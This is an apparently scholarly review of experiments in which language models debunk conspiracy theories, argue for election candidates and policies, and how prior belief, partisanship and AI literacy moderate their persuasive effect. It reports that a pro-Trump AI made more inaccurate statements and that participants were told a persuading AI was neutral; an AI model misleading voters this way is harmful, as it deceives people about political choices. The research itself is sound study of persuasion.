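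The theory's plausibility mattered more. In the second experiment, GPT-4 Turbo graded how plausible each theory was. The dialogue's effect was 16.3 points for the least plausible 30%, but it did not reduce belief in the 1.2% that were true, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments on human subjects. Only about 19 people held these true theories, but the result is what we would expect if participants were responding to evidence. A believer who resists may therefore have a better case rather than a more closed mind. If people give more importance to theories with some truth in them, part of the importance effect comes from the theories rather than the people.

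If importance itself makes people harder to move, that would fit both explanations of conspiracy belief. People who hold a theory because it meets a psychological need would likely call it important and resist giving it up. But an important belief also tends to have more supporting arguments and more links to other beliefs, and three rounds of dialogue may be too few to answer them all. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by giving committed believers much longer dialogues. If their beliefs then changed as much as everyone else's, the obstacle would be the number of arguments.

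### Do the moderators survive the correction?

In June 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern about the article. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers told the journal their corrected results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The main effect also has some independent support. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College.

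Costello and colleagues posted the corrected data on the public repository Dryad on 29 September 2026. The first experiment now has 748 people and the second 1,346, down from 774 and 1,553 in the manuscript. The average reduction in belief is still about 20%, and the revised abstract still describes an effect among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

The moderator results are less secure than the average effects. The original average effects were about ten standard errors from zero, so changes in who counts as a participant could hardly have erased them. The results for prior belief and importance were little more than two standard errors from zero (p = 0.022 and p = 0.025). The second experiment, which measured importance, also lost 13% of its sample. Removing a random 13% of participants would make a result at p = 0.025 lose significance about one time in three. The researchers did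 not remove people at random, so the true risk could be higher or lower.

The claim that the dialogue worked even at the highest level of importance is more fragile still. The effect there was 5.8 points (p = 0.038). The same estimate with 13% fewer people would have a p-value of about 0.053.

The result tables on Dryad cover topics including plausibility, types of theory and effects on other conspiracy beliefs, but they contain no corrected estimates for prior belief, importance or general conspiracy thinking. For a full reanalysis, Costello and colleagues refer readers to a larger package on Zenodo, which has the analysis code, a detailed record of the corrections and a replacement supplement. The Dryad release confirms the headline effect but not the moderators, so the p-values above should count as provisional. The best test is whether the same pattern appears in new samples.

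### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues chose beliefs that seemed especially hard to change, because antisemitic theories are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice and religious identity. In January 2025, they recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories, for example that Jewish families like the Rothschilds manipulate world events. One group had a debunking dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another discussed working from home. A third also discussed working from home, then read a message that said an AI had identified their belief as a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no evidence against it.

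The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat and by 9.3 points more than the warning. The effect is about as large as GPT-4 Turbo's effect on more familiar theories, so the long history of these beliefs did not make them harder to change. Participants were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since the warning made the study's purpose just as clear but had a smaller effect.

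The dialogue had a somewhat smaller effect on the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in the six theories overall, and on people who had rated Jews unfavourably beforehand. Rabb and colleagues had preregistered both tests. Before accepting a moderator, they required a better Akaike score, a higher R² and a significant test of fit. Hostility to Jews met all three requirements (p = 0.001). Overall antisemitic conspiracy belief narrowly failed the test of fit (p = 0.052), although the researchers describe its improvement as clear.

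Their supplement gives an R² gain of 0.052 for the hostility result, more than ten times any gain in the GPT-4 Turbo experiments. This is probably a misprint, because a gain that large in a sample of this size should have improved the Akaike score by far more than the reported 9 points. A gain of around 0.005 would fit much better.

The most prejudiced participants gave up less of the conspiracy theory than others did, but their attitude towards Jews improved more. The dialogue did not change the average participant's attitude, but it raised favourability by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale among the 266 people who had started with an unfavourable view. The scale may account for part of this difference, because these people had more room to become favourable.

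Rabb and colleagues estimated that about half of the effect on belief remained a month later. Belief in the treated group had fallen from 82 to 67, and it rose only slightly, to 70, over the month. The effect shrank mostly because the control group's ratings fell without any debunking.

### Election denial

Before the 2024 election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tried to persuade Republicans that fraud had not decided the 2020 election (*Dialogues on Democracy*). The supplement describes 1,170 participants in one experiment and 598 in another. The evidence-based dialogues used GPT-4 Turbo. In the first experiment, the comparison group talked with GPT-4o, which disagreed with them but was instructed not to use evidence or reasoning. The second experiment added a control group that debated cats and dogs.

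The effects were much smaller than in the earlier experiments. In the second experiment, evidence fitted to the person's own claims lowered belief that fraud had changed the result by 3.6 points more than the pet debate did, and certainty about their specific claim by 4.4 points more. In this almost entirely conservative sample, the fraud belief, which Donald Trump was repeating throughout a campaign, was harder to change than the average conspiracy theory. GPT-4 Turbo had lowered belief on the same subject by about 10 points in the 2024 experiments, which had a broader sample of believers.

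The firmest deniers mostly did not move least, as they should have if firm belief were the reason. The smooth curves showed no significant dependence on prior belief in either experiment. A straight-line interaction was significant in the first experiment (p = 0.030), where the effect shrank by 0.14 points for each extra point of prior belief. On that estimate, someone starting at 100 would move 5.6 points less than someone starting at 60. But this was one of eight such interactions across the two experiments, and the chance of at least one false positive among eight independent tests is about a third. In the second experiment, the same interaction was only 0.05 (p = 0.55).

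Hopkins and colleagues also separately analysed the group they call die-hards. In the first experiment, the evidence-based dialogue lowered die-hards' belief in decisive fraud by 4.2 points compared with the evidence-free argument, and everyone else's by 3.3. The standard errors are around 2 points, too large to conclude that die-hards moved more. But the results make it hard to argue that a separate group of immovable die-hards pulled down the average.

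The supplement also notes that, in every treatment condition, low initial scores tended to rise after the conversation and high ones tended to fall. Regression to the mean produces this pattern, so the trend is not evidence about susceptibility.

In the first experiment, 15% of people in the evidence-based chat quit, compared with 7% in the evidence-free one. If irritated deniers left early, the remaining participants would look more open to evidence than the full group was. But dropout does not seem to explain the result, because the estimated effect of the evidence-based chat barely changed under the assumption that everyone who quit had kept their original belief.

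### New theories, and dialogues without evidence

Conspiracy theories might be harder to give up once they are old and often repeated. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* studied new ones in the first days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the attempt was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Of the 789 participants, those in the treatment group had a five-turn dialogue with a language model. The dialogue reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with an unrelated chat or a fact sheet. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, treated participants were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new event.

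The July 2024 effect can't be safely compared with the 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations that Costello and colleagues reported for older theories. It looks weaker, which would be the reverse of what we'd expect if older beliefs were more entrenched. But Costello and colleagues divided by the spread of ratings before the dialogue, in a sample that contained nobody below 50. That spread was only about 15 points, which makes the standardised effect look large. Without the July 2024 effect in points, we can't tell from it whether fresh beliefs are easier or harder to change.

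*Just the facts*, a follow-up experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, bears on why firm believers move at all. It compared eight versions of the dialogue with GPT-4 among 1,297 people. The dialogue still reduced belief when the model was brief, when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade without counterevidence. Larger effects were associated with actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, rather than with any measure of commitment to the theory.

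This supports the explanation that believers had lacked good evidence against their own reasons. It does not prove that the most committed believers respond for the same reason as everyone else, because the overall result would look the same if a minority of them ignored the evidence.

### People who do not move at all

Outside the experiments, a noticeable minority of people do not change their belief. In September 2024, Costello's team opened a public website, DebunkBot, where anyone could argue with a GPT-4 model about a conspiracy theory. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, looked at the visitors who finished the conversation and shared their data. Of these, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The most common result, for 9% of these visitors, was a certainty rating of 100 both before and after the conversation.

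These people may be the immovable believers that the psychological theories describe, or they may be joking. The site invited visitors to test their beliefs against an AI, which makes holding out feel like winning. According to the AI's classification, 44% of the people who wrote a description had not described a conspiracy theory, and most of them continued anyway. The respondents were also highly educated, and 68% of those who gave a party leaned Democratic, so they do not resemble the country or the typical conspiracy believer. Dollman suspects that many who answer exactly 0 or 100 are trolling or do not understand what complete certainty means.

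Without a control group, it is impossible to tell how many of the 17% who became more certain would have given a higher rating anyway. In the randomised experiments with GPT-4 Turbo, the forest found no subgroup whose belief rose on average, but a few people in each group may still have become more certain.

The psychologist Robbie Sutton has objected to the optimistic reading of the original experiments because most participants still believed their theory afterwards. He is right about the numbers. In the first experiment, only 27.4% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the belief scale. The average treated participant's rating fell from about 84 to about 66, which is a move from fairly sure to leaning towards belief.

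Costello and colleagues conclude that many believers can revise their views, which is a more limited claim than that dialogues convert most of them. They stress that more than a quarter became uncertain after a conversation of about eight minutes. They also note that earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy belief had modest effects, averaging 0.16 standard deviations in a meta-analysis of 273 effects. This comparison overstates the dialogues' advantage, because ratings in their sample had a narrow spread and because many earlier studies tested other things, such as warning people before they encountered a theory. Even on a cautious reading, though, the dialogues reduced belief much more than earlier attempts did.

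Counting how many people stop believing also makes the firmest believers look more resistant than they are, because their belief has to drop further to cross the midpoint. Sutton's objection matters most if the goal is for people to abandon a theory after one conversation, since strong initial belief is a serious obstacle to that. The objection is much weaker evidence that firm believers respond less to the same argument. The experiments give more support to the idea that people resist because a theory is important to them than because they are certain of it, and even the finding about importance still needs replication.

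## Do partisans resist arguments against their own side?

People belong to a party as well as agree with it, so a committed Republican who warms to a Democratic candidate may feel disloyal to friends and family. By contrast, someone who stops believing that the moon landing was faked usually loses little. If any trait makes people resist a language model's arguments, partisanship should. Political scientists have two competing predictions about how partisans respond to a good argument from the other side.

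The first prediction comes from the theory of motivated reasoning, which holds that people often reason towards the conclusion they want rather than the most accurate one. Partisans want their side to be right, so they accept arguments for it quickly and search arguments against it for faults. In the mild version, they discount opposing evidence and change their views less than other people do. In the strong version, searching for counterarguments reminds them why they held their view, and they end up more convinced than before. Researchers call this a backlash, or belief backfire.

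The second prediction is parallel persuasion, meaning that supporters and opponents of a policy who see the same evidence should move in the same direction by similar amounts. The political scientist Alexander Coppock argued for it in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023), based on a series of survey experiments. People start with very different views because they have different values and have come across different information, but anyone who learns that a policy costs less than they thought has a reason to like it more. The two groups will still disagree about as much as before, so continued disagreement doesn't show that either side ignored the evidence.

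Suppose a model argues for Kamala Harris, and voters rate their preference from 0 (strong Harris) to 100 (strong Trump). Under parallel persuasion, an undecided voter might go from 50 to 45 and a Trump supporter from 90 to 85. A Trump supporter who discounts the argument might go only to 89, and one who reacts against it might go to 92. The smaller shift doesn't show whether the discounting is motivated reasoning, because a voter with good reason to think a source is biased should also give it less weight.

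### Three national elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's choice of national leader, a subject on which partisans should be especially hard to persuade. They ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The American sample had 1,259 Harris supporters and 1,047 Trump supporters.

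The American participants first rated their preference between the candidates and their likelihood of voting. They then chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, explained why, and had a three-round conversation with an AI randomly assigned to promote either Harris or Trump. The AI could search the internet, and its components included GPT-4o and Perplexity, according to a referee's report in the journal's *Peer Review File*. The Canadian experiment used GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models to promote Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. The Polish experiment used GPT and DeepSeek models to promote Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

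None of the three experiments had a control group that talked about something else. The treatment effect is therefore the difference in final preference between people who talked to one candidate's AI and people who talked to the other's. The table gives this difference for a person with an average prior preference. The figures for Canada and Poland come from the standard version of the dialogue, in which the AI could use facts.

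| Election | Participants in the experiment | Gap between the two AIs (points) | Change in the gap per standard deviation of prior preference (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | 0.8 (0.04 to 1.5) | 0.038 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 1.1 (−1.5 to 3.7) | 0.41 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.1 (−1.3 to 5.6) | 0.23 |

In the American experiment, the gap was about 3.7 points among people one standard deviation towards Trump and 2.1 among people one standard deviation towards Harris, a small difference that is only just significant. The Canadian and Polish interactions are not significant, but their intervals are too wide to show that both sides responded equally. In Poland, the gap could differ by as much as 11 points between people one standard deviation to either side of the average.

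The Polish result also depended on the model. With GPT, the gap grew by 6.2 points for each standard deviation towards Nawrocki (p = 0.019), but with DeepSeek it shrank by about 1.3. If one side's voters were generally easier to persuade, the pattern should have appeared with both models. This comparison included only 523 people, so chance may explain much of it.

### What the interaction with prior preference can't show

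These interactions mostly test whether the gap between the two AI conditions differs between Trump and Harris supporters, not whether partisans resist arguments against their own side. Suppose every voter moves 1 point towards their own candidate after talking to that candidate's AI and 5 points towards the other candidate after talking to the other AI. The gap between the two conditions is then 1 + 5 = 6 points in both groups. If partisans instead resist strongly, so that their own candidate's AI moves them 5 points and the other AI moves them only 1, the gap is still 6 points in both groups. The interaction is zero in both cases, even though partisans resist the other side's arguments only in the second.

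The interaction would show a difference between the two camps, for example if Trump supporters were more open to Harris than Harris supporters were to Trump. That difference might come from the arguments rather than the people. Trump supporters heard the case for the other candidate from the pro-Harris AI, while Harris supporters heard it from the pro-Trump AI, which made more inaccurate statements. The researchers also instructed each AI to approach its candidate's supporters and opponents differently.

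Lin and colleagues report that the American dialogues changed preferences mostly among people who opposed the AI's candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that participants in all three countries moved towards their less preferred candidate. These results are strong evidence against a general backlash, and they also count against the idea that partisans ignore the other side's arguments.

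This result doesn't show that opponents are more open than supporters, because supporters could barely move further toward their own side. In the American experiment, the standard deviation of prior preference was around 40 points, close to the maximum of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, so most people must have started near one end or the other.

Without a neutral control group, researchers can also mistake regression to the mean for openness to the other side. One Polish result may show the size of this regression. After talking to a pro-Nawrocki AI that avoided facts, Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent. Lin and colleagues say the AI caused this, but regression to the mean could have produced some or all of it.

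The comparison between the two AIs avoids this problem because people in both conditions drift alike, so it is the best evidence that the dialogues persuaded people. Most of that persuasion must have occurred among opponents, at least in the United States, because supporters had so little room to move.

Much of the AIs' persuasive effect depended on their use of facts. When the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In the United States, the gap was about 3.8 points in conversations about policy and 2 points in conversations about the candidates' personal qualities. If opponents heavily discounted evidence against their own side, removing that evidence should have made much less difference.

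### Supporters gain in turnout instead

The AIs also tried to change people's interest in voting, and this did affect the supporters. In the American experiment, Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting was 2.2 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump AI than after talking to the pro-Harris one. For Harris supporters, it was 2.1 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris AI.

This effect was smaller among people who already planned to vote. It fell by 2.6 points for each standard deviation of prior voting likelihood among Trump supporters (p = 0.025) and by 1.8 among Harris supporters (p = 0.095). These declines are probably ceiling effects rather than resistance among the most committed voters, because at least half of each group started with a voting likelihood of 100.

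Lin and colleagues also compared people whose ratings started at 100 with those who started lower. Among Trump supporters, the effect was 0.8 points for those at 100 and 4.0 points for those below it. Among Harris supporters, it was 0.5 and 5.2 points. Ratings that start at 100 can't rise, so the small effects there mean that people's ratings slipped a little less after talking to their own candidate's AI than after talking to the other candidate's.

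In Canada, neither candidate's AI significantly raised turnout intentions among that candidate's supporters overall. Intentions rose by more than 5 points among supporters who started below the median and fell by 1.2 points among Carney supporters who started at 100. But these are changes from before to after the conversation, so regression to the mean could explain them.

An AI could gain votes from both sides, because opponents changed their preference and supporters became more likely to vote. The pro-Harris AI raised the share of people who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the effect did not differ significantly between Harris and Trump supporters (difference −0.2 points, interval −2.0 to 1.7). This matches the division between attitudes and actions in the 2026 petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues.

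One of the journal's referees argued that a supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. The change in voting intentions also partly answers this question. Stated vote changed by around 2 percentage points, so some people changed their answer, though not many.

### A ballot measure with a control group

A smaller experiment in the same article tests more cleanly whether people with strong views resist persuasion. The 501 participants rated their support, from 0 to 100, for a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Lin and colleagues then assigned strong opponents (below 20) to either an AI that argued for the measure or a control conversation, and strong supporters (above 80) to either an AI that argued against it or a control conversation. People in between talked to an AI that argued for one side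 or the other.

Strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards the measure compared with their controls (95% interval 6.0 to 23.7). Strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it (2.3 to 8.9). Among people in between, the two AIs produced a gap of 22.7 points, or about 11 in each direction if both sides were equally persuasive. Neither strong group moved further towards its own side, and the strong opponents moved at least as far as the people in the middle.

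Opponents seem to have moved further than supporters, but the difference of 9.3 points is only borderline significant, with a standard error of 4.7. If it is real, it may reflect the arguments more than the people. For example, opponents of psychedelics may never have heard the case for their medical use, while supporters have probably heard most of the objections. Psychedelics divide the parties less clearly than a presidential election does, so this tests strong opinion more than party loyalty.

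### Policy chats with models that lean left or right

The clearest sign of partisan resistance comes from the 2026 version of the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues. Its 1,523 American participants (610 Democrats, 550 Republicans and 363 independents) each considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, which gave 6,072 observations. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to a conservative-leaning model, a liberal-leaning model, a balanced chat or no chat. They told some of the leaning models to argue their side and let the others discuss the topic naturally. On gun control, the conservative-leaning models included Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and the liberal-leaning ones included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

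After the chat, participants chose whether to support or oppose the proposal. Models that argued a side shifted these choices by 10.6 percentage points more than models that behaved naturally, which had no detectable average effect. Both conservative and liberal models persuaded people when they argued a side.

Five of the six preregistered moderators made no reliable difference, among them familiarity with language models, news use and trust in the models. The sixth was whether the model's position went against the participant's own party, and people moved less when it did. Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted that people would move about as far in either case, as parallel persuasion implies. In the table, 0.5 means the model's effect on the odds was half as large.

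| Conversations | Effect when the model opposed the person's party, relative to when it did not (odds ratio, 95% interval) | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 (0.31 to 0.83) | 0.037 |
| Model behaved naturally | 0.55 (0.31 to 0.97) | 0.082 |
| Model argued a side | 0.48 (0.24 to 0.92) | 0.140 |

The result is significant after correction only when all the conversations are combined. But the three estimates are nearly the same, so the results in the two subsets are probably not significant because the samples are smaller. Nothing suggests that party mattered in only one type of conversation.

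Partisans still seem to have moved towards the side a model argued, even when it opposed their party. Comparing the conservative and liberal models that argued a side gives an overall odds ratio of about 3.3. If about half of the conversations were with an opposing model, the ratio of 0.48 implies odds ratios of roughly 4.8 for people whose party the model did not oppose and 2.3 for people whose party it did. This is consistent with partisans discounting opposing arguments, but not with a backlash against them.

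For models that behaved naturally, the overall odds ratio was 0.98, so the same calculation gives about 1.3 and 0.7. The 0.7 would mean that partisans moved away from models that opposed their party, even though these models weren't trying to persuade anyone. It would be odd for motivated reasoning to cause a backlash against natural discussion but not against open advocacy. These figures are rough, and chance could explain the 0.7.

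Another possibility is that the chats taught people where their own party stood. The chat window suggested questions to ask, including who supported and who opposed the proposal. A Democrat who learned that most Democrats supported it might have moved towards the party's position whatever the model argued. Partisans would then appear to accept arguments for their own side and resist arguments against it, even if they judged every argument fairly. Aldahoul and colleagues didn't test this or offer another explanation. Their pilot had pointed in the opposite direction, so it is too early to be confident that the pattern is real.

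### A choice between support and opposition

Aldahoul and colleagues asked participants for their position on each topic only once, after the chat. Because participants were randomly assigned, the researchers can still fairly estimate the average effect within each party, for example by comparing Republicans who talked to a liberal model with Republicans who had no chat. But they can't tell which people changed their minds or how close those people were to doing so beforehand.

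A question with only two answers also hides most movement among firm opponents, who can move a long way and still answer "oppose". Odds ratios partly correct for this if opinions are spread out similarly in both groups. But if opponents are bunched at the far end, odds ratios don't correct for it, and the same movement in both groups would look like resistance among opponents.

Prior ratings also make an experiment much more precise. In the American election experiment, the regression that included prior preference accounted for 94% of the variation in final preference. Without the prior ratings, the standard error of the 2.9-point effect would have been about four times as large, and the effect would not have been significant. Aldahoul and colleagues instead included party and ideology, which predict a person's position on a particular proposal much less well. They also stopped recruiting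 at about 1,500 people instead of the planned maximum of 2,000, because the models that behaved naturally were so unlikely to show an effect. Stopping early was a sensible way to save money, but it left less data for testing moderators.

### Attacking the issue a person cares about most

Even if most people respond to evidence in parallel, a minority may move away from arguments against their views on the few issues they care about deeply. Velez, in *The Fairest Test*, points out that motivated reasoning requires an attitude strong enough to defend. When every participant reads the same argument about gun control, some care a great deal about the issue and others hardly at all, so the average effect can hide a backlash among those who care.

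Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, designed experiments to find such a backlash. They identified issues on which each participant held deep convictions, then had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write arguments against those convictions. Because the issues varied by participant, the researchers could test the role of attitude strength directly, without relying on enough people in the sample to care about a topic the researchers chose.

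The results didn't support a general rule that opposing arguments either soften or harden people's views. *What Drives Polarization*, Wippell's summary for the American Political Science Association, reports that the way people argue mattered as well as the subject. So a strong attitude may be necessary for a backlash, but it isn't enough on its own.

Hostile wording could matter because an insult gives people something to react to besides the evidence. Someone who reads that only a fool could oppose abortion might give a more extreme rating in reply to the insult, without having thought about the argument. To separate reactions to tone from reactions to evidence, an experimenter could present the same evidence in civil and hostile words and compare both with a control group. If only the hostile version made people's views more extreme, the backlash would be a response to tone, and a polite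 model could avoid it.

Newer models are usually polite, which may be one reason large experiments rarely find a backlash. According to one referee's summary of the American election experiment, dialogues persuaded more when they were polite and relied on facts, though this was only a correlation. The experiment's dialogues also focused on the issue or quality that each person had called most important, so a backlash should have appeared there if caring about an issue were enough to cause one.

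But an AI can promote a candidate without attacking what a voter cares about. In one example from the Polish experiment, the AI argued that Nawrocki had both the convictions and the political support to strengthen border control and protect Polish jobs. A voter worried about immigration could accept that without changing their views on immigration. Velez and Liu's counterarguments attacked the conviction itself, which should be harder to change. They also used GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models, so their results are weak evidence of how well a 2026 model could argue against someone's deepest convictions.

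### Why the experiments can disagree

Lin and colleagues found the most movement among opponents, while Aldahoul and colleagues found less movement among opponents than among other people. The same dialogue could produce both results, because supporters had almost no room to move on the first study's scale of candidate preference, and the second study's support-or-oppose question hides most movement among firm opponents.

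The experiments also gave the models different information about participants. In the election experiments, the researchers gave the AI each person's preference and separate instructions for opponents. Aldahoul and colleagues did not tell their models in advance whether a participant was a Democrat or a Republican. A model told that it is facing an opponent can start from common ground, but withholding personal information in one Polish condition did not significantly reduce the average effect.

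Partisans' resistance may also depend on what they expect from the chatbot. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. But the researchers write in their own description of the American experiment that they told participants the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained its real instructions in the debriefing. People who expect a neutral conversation have less reason to be wary than people who know they are talking to the other side's advocate, so the American results may understate how much partisans would resist a chatbot that carried a campaign's logo.

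In most of these comparisons, the subject of the conversation made a larger difference than partisanship. The average effect was more than three times as large in Canada and Poland as in the United States, where voters already knew a lot about Trump. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, persuasion was strongest on taxes (odds ratio 1.68) and not statistically significant on policing (1.23). The subject is therefore probably a better predictor of how far a partisan will move than the person's party.

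Parallel persuasion explains the direction of these results well, since partisans usually moved towards the evidence even when it favoured the other side. It is still uncertain whether they moved as far as everyone else. The ballot measure study suggests that people with strong views can move as far as moderates, but the policy chats suggest that partisans discount arguments against their party by about half. The ballot measure study is the better-designed test because it had prior ratings and a control group, but it was small and less partisan.

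Partisans can also resist by leaving the conversation. Between 6% and 11% of participants in the three election experiments did not finish. The researchers found no difference in dropout between the two candidates' AIs, but this check has the same limitation as the interaction with prior preference. If Trump supporters quit the pro-Harris AI as often as Harris supporters quit the pro-Trump AI, dropout would be equal in both conditions even if everyone who left did so because the AI argued against their candidate. Many more people could quit outside an experiment, where nobody is paid to stay.

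## Does knowing more about the subject or about AI protect people?

The election experiments moved American voters, who already knew a lot about Donald Trump, much less than they moved Canadians and Poles. One possible reason is that well-informed people are harder to persuade, because an argument contains less that is new to them. But "well-informed" can mean several things, and researchers measure each of them differently:

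- Subject knowledge is what someone knows about the disputed question, such as gun laws or genetically modified crops. A researcher can test it with factual questions or simply ask people how much they know.
- Political knowledge is what someone knows about politics in general, such as which party controls Congress. Political scientists often test it, but some experiments with language models record interest in politics or news habits instead.
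- AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and where they fail. Tests of it exist, but the persuasion experiments have mostly relied on self-ratings.

A self-rating measures confidence as well as knowledge. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may rate their understanding of AI at 6 out of 7 without knowing how a model learns to write. If knowledge protects people but overconfidence makes them careless, the two effects may cancel out in a self-rating.

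### Why the moderately informed might move most

The best-known theory of political knowledge and persuasion comes from the political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, a message changes someone's opinion only if the person receives it, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then accepts it:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given reception)

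Political knowledge affects the two probabilities in opposite directions. Well-informed people follow the news, so they receive more messages. But they are less likely to accept a message that conflicts with their own politics, because they recognize the conflict and know the counterarguments. The table shows this with invented numbers.

| Political knowledge | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of accepting it once received | Chance of changing opinion | The same chance if everyone receives it |
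|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 16% | 80% |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| High | 90% | 20% | 18% | 20% |

During an ordinary campaign, moderately informed people change their views most. The least informed would accept almost any message but hear very few, while the best informed hear nearly all of them and reject most. The last column shows that this pattern depends on some people hearing more than others. When a message reaches everyone, only acceptance matters, so the least informed change their views most.

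An experimental dialogue comes close to this second case. Researchers pay participants to take part, so people who never follow politics are as likely to receive the argument as people who always do. Reception is still imperfect because some participants write nothing during the chat and others may not understand the replies they read. But a dialogue should mostly remove the hump, so that persuasion declines steadily as knowledge rises.

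Dialogue may also weaken that decline, because it changes acceptance. A language model can answer an informed person's counterarguments, which a television advertisement can't do. If it answers well, informed people lose part of their advantage in resisting persuasion. A flat relationship between knowledge and persuasion is therefore also plausible, though Zaller's model alone would not predict it.

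Outside experiments, people choose whether to ask a chatbot about politics. If well-informed people ask more often, they will receive more of its arguments than others do, and moderately informed people could again be persuaded most. An experiment in which everyone receives the arguments therefore can't show who is persuaded most in everyday use.

### Knowledge of politics and of the disputed subject

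Aldahoul and colleagues ran political chats with language models and preregistered tests of whether people's interest in politics, breadth of news consumption or familiarity with language models affected how far they moved. None of the three made a reliable difference. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that people with more of the trait moved less towards the model's position.

| Trait | Change in the models' effect per standard deviation of the trait (odds ratio, 95% interval) |
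|---|---|
| Interest in politics | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.21) |
| Breadth of news consumption | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.16) |
| Familiarity with language models | 0.99 (0.83 to 1.18) |

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that persuasion was not confined to the least informed or least engaged people. The data support that conclusion, but they don't show that knowledge makes no difference. Across all conversations, the models' average effect was an odds ratio of 1.48. If the true figure for familiarity were 0.83, the bottom of its interval, the odds ratio would be about 1.23 for people one standard deviation above average in familiarity and 1.78 for people one standard deviation below. The experiment therefore could not rule out that familiarity protects people substantially.

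These tests also look for a straight-line relationship. That suits the steady decline that Zaller's model predicts when everyone receives the message, but the tests could miss a pattern in which people in the middle are persuaded most. Interest in politics is not the same as knowledge, since some people follow politics as they would a sport and know little about policy.

There is very little evidence on whether people who know more about a subject, as measured by a test, are harder to persuade. Aldahoul and colleagues did not test what participants knew about gun control, immigration, policing or taxes, so their results can't show whether tax experts would have resisted the model's arguments about taxes.

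In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the models' lead over human persuaders depended on how much people already knew about the issue. This could be because informed people respond differently to models, to humans, or to both.

The contrast between the American election and the Canadian and Polish ones is weaker evidence still, because the parties, candidates and models also differed across the three countries. To isolate the effect of subject knowledge, researchers would have to give participants a factual test some days before the dialogue, randomly assign them to the dialogue or a control chat, and compare treatment effects among people with similar prior beliefs. Comparing people with similar beliefs guards against ceiling effects, since experts often hold firmer views.

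### Do people who know about AI resist it better?

Some early evidence suggested that knowing more about the subject or about AI does protect people. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had Americans talk to politically slanted versions of ChatGPT. The sample was 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats across two experiments, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*. Participants gave opinions on political topics and made political decisions. In both tasks, those who had talked to a slanted model were more likely to lean the same way, even when the slant opposed their own party.

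In a 2025 paper by Fisher and colleagues, participants who reported knowing more about AI were persuaded less. The researchers describe this correlation as weak and suggest that AI education might help to protect people. People have often used the result to argue for such education.

The sample is small for a finding about moderators. In an experiment with 299 people, two equal conditions and one outcome per person, the treatment effect would have to differ by about 0.65 standard deviations between the more and less knowledgeable halves for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many whole treatment effects in this field are smaller than that. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* lists further limits: the experiments used one model, allowed few exchanges and measured only immediate effects.

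Aldahoul and colleagues had about five times as many participants, tested more recent models and found no sign that familiarity protected people. Both results could hold, because a person can use a chatbot every day, know little about AI and assume that the chatbot is neutral. Aldahoul and colleagues similarly suggest that believing a model to be unbiased may matter more than having used one, but they found that perceived neutrality did not reliably moderate the effect either.

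### A dialogue about genetically modified food

*Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study from China, separates knowing about AI from having used it. In the study, 813 people discussed their concerns about genetically modified food with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model. Participants stated their main concern, then asked one to five further questions. Their average attitude towards the food rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a 7-point scale.

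Xi and colleagues asked participants to rate their own AI literacy before the conversation, with one set of items on knowledge of AI and another on practical experience with it. They also measured trust in scientists, then analysed the 556 people who saw the food as risky separately from the 257 who viewed it more favourably.

Among the people who saw the food as risky, those with more AI experience changed their attitudes less (p = 0.007), while those with more AI knowledge changed them more (p = 0.042). Xi and colleagues suggest that understanding AI makes people trust it, while frequent use exposes them to its mistakes.

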